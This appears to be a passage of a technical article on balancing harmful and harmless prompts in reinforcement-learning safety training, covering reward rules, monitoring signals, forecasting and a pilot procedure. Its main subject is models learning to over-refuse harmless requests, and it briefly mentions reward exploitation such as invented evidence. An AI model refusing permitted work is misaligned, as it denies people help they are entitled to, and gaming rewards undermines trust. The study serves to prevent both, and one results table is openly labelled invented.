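Beam has the lowest whole-set share in the table, but 83% of its safety tasks are harmful. Among single mixes that include harmless prompts, only the 90% end of the TARS sweep has a higher proportion. Shares can also differ depending on whether they are measured in examples or tokens. In the supervised stage before Beam's reinforcement learning, safety examples made up 1.62% of the examples but 0.18% of the tokens, because refusals are short.

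General-purpose models are harder to place in the table. NVIDIA's overview of reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists safety as one of about fifteen domains but doesn't give their shares. It notes that with more domains, each supplies fewer samples per batch, which dilutes its signal and makes the balance harder to set. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) does give shares for its two sets of roughly 260,000 prompts, but safety isn't among its six domains. The developers limited multiple-choice questions, the smallest domain, to 9% of one set and 4% of the other because too many hurt the model's ability to follow instructions, the same kind of spillover that refusals can cause.

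NVIDIA also worked on the balance before reinforcement learning began, by training the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on pairs of responses to each safety prompt. When the prompt was safe, the losing response was a refusal written from a template. This addresses the gap that led to the collapse in Mu and colleagues' first run, though it is again uncertain whether the training also covers refusals worded differently.

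### From a published mix to a refusal rate

Beam answers 81.5% of harmless requests in Reflection AI's own conversational test, and refuses or deflects the other 18.5% or so. The test counts a "pivot" towards something safer as a failure on a harmless request, so the figure isn't comparable with a count of outright refusals on XSTest.

Nobody can trace that 18.5% to the prompt mix, even with the mix published, because the rate changed at every stage. Reinforcement learning raised refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%, in relative terms. Reflection AI then merged the alignment teacher with a version trained for coding and other agentic work by having a student model imitate both. This lowered refusal of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. Working backwards from the final figures gives approximate rates for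 each stage.

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or deflected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 86% | 83% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 74% |
| After merging (the released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

The cluster argument predicts the fall in the middle row. A judge marked each safety task as passed or failed, so refusing a harmful prompt gained as much as refusing a harmless one lost. Under those rewards, refusal earns more than compliance in a cluster once more than half of its prompts are harmful, and 83% of the safety tasks were harmful. The supervised model also failed on harmful and harmless requests at similar rates, about 14% and 17%. If failure rates were similar on the training prompts, both kinds would have produced mixed groups about equally often, and most of the safety updates would have come from harmful prompts. But Reflection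 AI doesn't report a run with a different ratio, so the ratio is only a likely cause.

It is also unclear why merging restored compliance. Reflection AI assigned each type of task to the more suitable teacher, or picked between them at random with a set probability. If the agentic teacher refused less, imitating it on some tasks could have made the student less cautious on others. Whatever the reason, assigning tasks to teachers works like setting a second prompt mix, with its own shares. NVIDIA's version of the method has an explicit weight for each domain.

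### Adjusting the balance during training

A developer can also set a target and let training find the balance. The standard tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while a constraint is broken and falls while it is met. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, applies the idea to language models, with one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. Training maximises helpfulness minus $m$ times harm, and adjusts $m$ as it goes. In its simplest form, with $\hat{C}_k$ for the average harm measured at step $k$, $c$ for the limit and $\alpha$ for a small step size, the rule is

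$$m_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ m_k + \alpha(\hat{C}_k - c)\big).$$

If the responses are more harmful than the limit allows, the penalty grows, so the developer no longer has to guess how large it should be. In the earlier calculation, the multiplier $m$ scales $s$, the reward gained by refusing a harmful prompt, so refusing a cluster increases reward when its harmful fraction exceeds $d/(ms+d)$. With $s = 1$ and $d = 0.7$, the threshold is 41% at $m = 1$, 26% at $m = 2$ and 58% at $m = 0.5$.

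The rule limits harm but not refusals. If the harm limit is very strict, the multiplier keeps growing and refusal becomes the best response to an increasing number of harmless prompts. A developer worried about collapse could instead maximise safety and use a multiplier on the refusal penalty to limit refusals of harmless prompts. Both versions suit PPO. GRPO's normalisation cancels the scale of a reward, so a multiplier works there only when it weights one of two scores summed in the same reward, or when the method skips the division by the standard deviation, as FRPO does.

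Under GRPO, the natural quantity to adjust is the share itself. Let $h_k$ be the current share of harmful prompts, $\hat\rho_k$ the measured refusal rate on a held-out set of harmless prompts, and $\rho^*$ the highest acceptable rate. One simple rule, offered here as an illustration, is

$$\ln\frac{h_{k+1}}{1-h_{k+1}} = \ln\frac{h_k}{1-h_k} - \eta\,(\hat\rho_k - \rho^*).$$

If the share is 30%, the refusal limit is 5%, the policy refuses 12% of the held-out prompts, and $\eta$ is 5, the next share is about 23%. Updating the share in log-odds keeps it between 0 and 1.

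If the refusals fall on borderline prompts, the replacements should be borderline prompts too. The rule has to act before a collapse, because even a large share of harmless prompts corrects one only slowly. The runs in the table don't show how well the rule would work, since each used a mix chosen beforehand. NVIDIA measured rewards on its tasks before training Nemotron 3 Ultra and used them to build a curriculum with a method based on a Gaussian distribution, but it applied the method to the whole mixture, so this was not a separate test on safety prompts.

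Dropping prompts that the policy has mastered is more common. The Qwen team's filter removed prompts on which all eight responses were safe, and Reflection AI dropped tasks that the supervised model already handled reliably. By the mixed-group formula, such prompts would have contributed almost nothing at the start of training. But a prompt that draws an unsafe answer 10% of the time has a 43% chance of producing eight safe ones, and at 1% the chance is 92%, so the Qwen filter removes most prompts on which failures are rare. It also removed prompts on which every answer was unsafe. GRPO can't learn from those at first, but they include the attacks that most need attention, and a supervised stage could teach the model to handle them.

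Filtering harmless prompts this way, once and before training, is riskier, because it removes the ones that would push back if refusals spread to them. A safer alternative is to sample each prompt $i$ with a probability that depends on its current success rate $\hat p_i$:

$$P(i) \propto \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i) + \epsilon.$$

The first term favours prompts on which the policy is inconsistent, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps mastered prompts in training. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, training would draw a prompt with a 50% success rate about 13 times as often as one the policy nearly always gets right. The share of harmful prompts will drift unless the developer applies the rule within each kind of prompt.

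### Signs of a collapse in progress

Training reward alone is a poor warning sign of exploitation. Yao and colleagues distinguish the reward from the correctness of the response, and look for exploitation where the two diverge. In their safety experiments, they watch for over-refusal, invented evidence and "template collapse", in which responses converge on one stock form.

In Kim and colleagues' run on harmful prompts alone, the first visible sign of refusal collapse was that reward rose while response length fell. Pappas saw the same pattern in the first part of his run with 68% malicious prompts.

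| Training step | Reward | Average length (tokens) | Groups with identical rewards | Responses cut off at the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.44 | 171 | 37.5% | 86% |
| 500 | 0.48 | 139 | 57.5% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 102 | 75% | 23% |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 189 | 85% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 1.07 | 190 | 95% | 97% |

After step 1,000, responses became long again, and an alarm based on length alone would have switched off. The fraction of groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no reward signal, kept rising and reached 95% by the end. Pappas summarises this as 95% of training steps having no signal, though in his log the fraction reached that level only near the end. He recommends watching this fraction before the reward, treating 50% as a sign of trouble and 80% as the end of useful learning.

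His figures don't support his conclusion that the policy had learned to give the shortest possible refusal to everything. He published a simplified version of the reward, which gave 1.2 for refusing a malicious prompt, −1.2 for complying with it, −0.6 for refusing a benign prompt, and between 1.0 and 1.3 for answering it, with a bonus for length. Under this version, a policy that refused everything would have averaged about 0.63, but the run's reward on held-out prompts reached 1.04. He also reported that the three versions of the model each answered all 57 benign test queries.

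If the held-out prompts had the same mix and each benign answer earned the full 1.3, an average reward of 1.04 could equally come from a policy that refuses every attack and about a third of the benign prompts, or from one that answers every benign prompt and complies with about 12% of attacks.

Uniform groups, in which every response earns the same reward, don't prove a collapse, because a policy that handles every prompt correctly and consistently also produces them. The length bonus made ties more likely here because it stopped growing at 500 characters. Once responses ran to nearly 200 tokens, every answer to a benign prompt earned the same maximum. A high fraction of uniform groups shows that the policy has nearly stopped learning. To find out whether it behaves well at that point, a developer has to count uniform groups of refusals and of answers separately for each kind of prompt.

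The second run illustrates the opposite error. Pappas started from a model that had already learned to refuse, balanced the prompts, lowered the learning rate and sampled four responses per prompt instead of eight. Only 17.5% of groups were uniform at the end, even though smaller groups are more likely to be uniform, and he considers this run the healthier one. But refusing everything would have earned 0.30 on a balanced set, and the policy scored 0.23 on held-out prompts. If those prompts were also balanced, the policy earned less reward than it would have by always refusing. Because he changed several things at once, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of the share of harmful prompts.

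It is therefore useful to work out in advance what a policy that always refuses would earn. If $r_H$ is the reward for refusing a harmful prompt and $r_B$ the reward for refusing a harmless one, this baseline is

$$h\,r_H + (1-h)\,r_B.$$

A policy may be refusing everything if its reward levels off near this value with a low spread, but not if its reward levels off well above it.

The most direct check is the refusal rate on held-out harmless prompts, with borderline and ordinary requests counted separately. Ordinary requests matter because habits learned on one type of task can spread to others. Reflection AI trained Beam on some tasks that required clarifying questions, then noticed it asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. In response, the company added penalties to the reward for general conversation, including one for unwarranted refusals. It set each penalty's weight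 according to the grader's precision against human labels.

Evaluation should measure refusals with a different method from the one used for the reward. The Qwen team evaluated safety with a larger language model and a separate classifier instead of its own guard model. Pappas used keywords for both the reward and the evaluation. His list of refusal phrases at one point included "I can", so helpful replies that began "I can help you with that" counted as refusals. Later, the trained model declined some requests by citing the law or pointing to crisis services, and the keyword test counted these as failures to refuse.

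KL divergence from the starting model also helps with diagnosis, because it shows how far the policy has moved. The FRPO researchers tuned the penalty so that their safety-trained models finished with a divergence of about 0.1 per token. When they later fine-tuned those models on other data, helpfulness began to fall at around 0.3, although this threshold may not apply to other set-ups. Another useful measurement is entropy, the unpredictability of the output. It usually falls as a policy settles on stock refusals, but it rose sharply when the same researchers removed a stabilising term from FRPO and the responses turned to gibberish. A developer should therefore set alarms for both rises and falls in entropy.

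### Forecasting refusals from the starting model

Some of this is predictable before training begins. Reflection AI borrowed an equation from population genetics to forecast which behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of rollouts that show a behaviour, and $L = \ln(\pi/(1-\pi))$ its log-odds. Let $g$ be the gap between the average reward of those rollouts and that of the others in the group, measured in standard deviations. Then, approximately,

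$$\frac{dL}{dt} = 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. The company estimated the constant from one completed run, and measured $\pi$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups of responses at step zero. A related equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The usual alternative, which assumes the policy will eventually match the best of several attempts, gave 0.46.

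For a given $g$, a behaviour that appears in 1% of rollouts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half of them. A bad reward can therefore increase refusals much faster in a starting model that already refuses many borderline prompts than in one that rarely does. Developers have reason to measure refusals before reinforcement learning and, if necessary, reduce them with supervised training.

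The equation probably underestimates over-refusal if a developer measures $g$ on harmless prompts alone. Beam's reward failed every refusal of a harmless task, so refusing had a negative $g$ on those prompts and should have become rarer. Instead, compliance with harmless requests fell by a tenth in the company's test. The harmful prompts presumably caused the drop, and the equation leaves out their influence when a developer applies it to one kind of prompt at a time. Measuring $g$ over a mixture of harmful and borderline prompts, in the proportions that training will use, would include their influence. Reflection AI's examples of successful forecasts are formatting habits, so the equation's value for predicting refusals is still uncertain.

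### A procedure for choosing a share

The developer should first decide, before seeing any results, how many refusals of harmless prompts are acceptable. The limit depends on how the model will be used. Pappas wanted a model to review security logs in the background. He thought a false alarm was worse than a missed attack in that setting, because false alarms teach staff to ignore the queue. Yet his reward penalised missed attacks twice as heavily as false refusals. Writing down the limit first makes this kind of contradiction easier to notice.

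Suppose a developer wants the model to refuse at most 5% of borderline prompts and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The developer collects 1,000 borderline prompts from a source not used in training, along with ordinary requests and both plain and disguised harmful ones. The developer also keeps a second borderline set unused until the end. Scoring sample answers and refusals with the reward before training is also worthwhile, since this would have exposed the fault behind the collapse Mu and colleagues reported.

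The developer then does short pilot runs with different mixes of prompts. For example, if 4,000 of 40,000 prompts concern safety, the developer keeps both totals fixed and varies only how many of the 4,000 are harmful, filling the rest with borderline prompts. The refuse-to-answer ratio and the harmful share of the whole set still rise together, as in the TARS sweep, but the other 36,000 prompts stay the same. The developer runs each mix twice with different random seeds and tunes the KL penalty so that every policy ends up about equally far from the starting model. Otherwise, a mix might look safer only because its policy moved further.

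The results below are invented. The last column gives the upper end of a 95% interval that reflects the number of test prompts.

| Harmful part of the safety prompts | Harmful share of the whole set | Successful attacks | Borderline refusals, two runs | Average | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 14% | 1.6%, 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 45% | 4.5% | 8% | 2.9%, 3.5% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 6% | 5% | 4.1%, 5.7% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
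| 75% | 7.5% | 3% | 9.2%, 11.0% | 10.1% | 12.0% |

The developer should choose 45%, the safest mix that stays under the limit with a margin for error. The 60% mix meets the limit on average, but one of its two runs exceeded it. To compare two mixes on the same test prompts, the developer can use a paired bootstrap, as Reflection AI does, resampling the prompts many times and recalculating the difference between the models each time. This shows how much of the gap depends on the particular prompts in the test. It doesn't measure variation between training runs, so the repeated runs are necessary.

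If 8% successful attacks is too many, raising the harmful share would reduce them only by increasing refusals. It would be better to repeat the 60% pilot with closer borderline prompts or a more accurate reward, and see whether refusals fall below the limit. The developer should also count prompts by the kind of response they need, because two mixes with the same harmful share can differ greatly in these proportions. For example, NVIDIA's safety data for the supervised training of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) separates prompts that call for a helpline, a brief refusal, or an answer to the harmless part of the request.

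The chosen mix then needs a full-size run, because larger models tend to separate harmful and borderline prompts better than the pilots did. It also needs a test on the unused borderline set. The limit should apply to the model that people will use. For example, under a 20% limit on Beam's own harmless test, the alignment teacher would have failed at about 26%, while the merged model would have passed at 18.5%.
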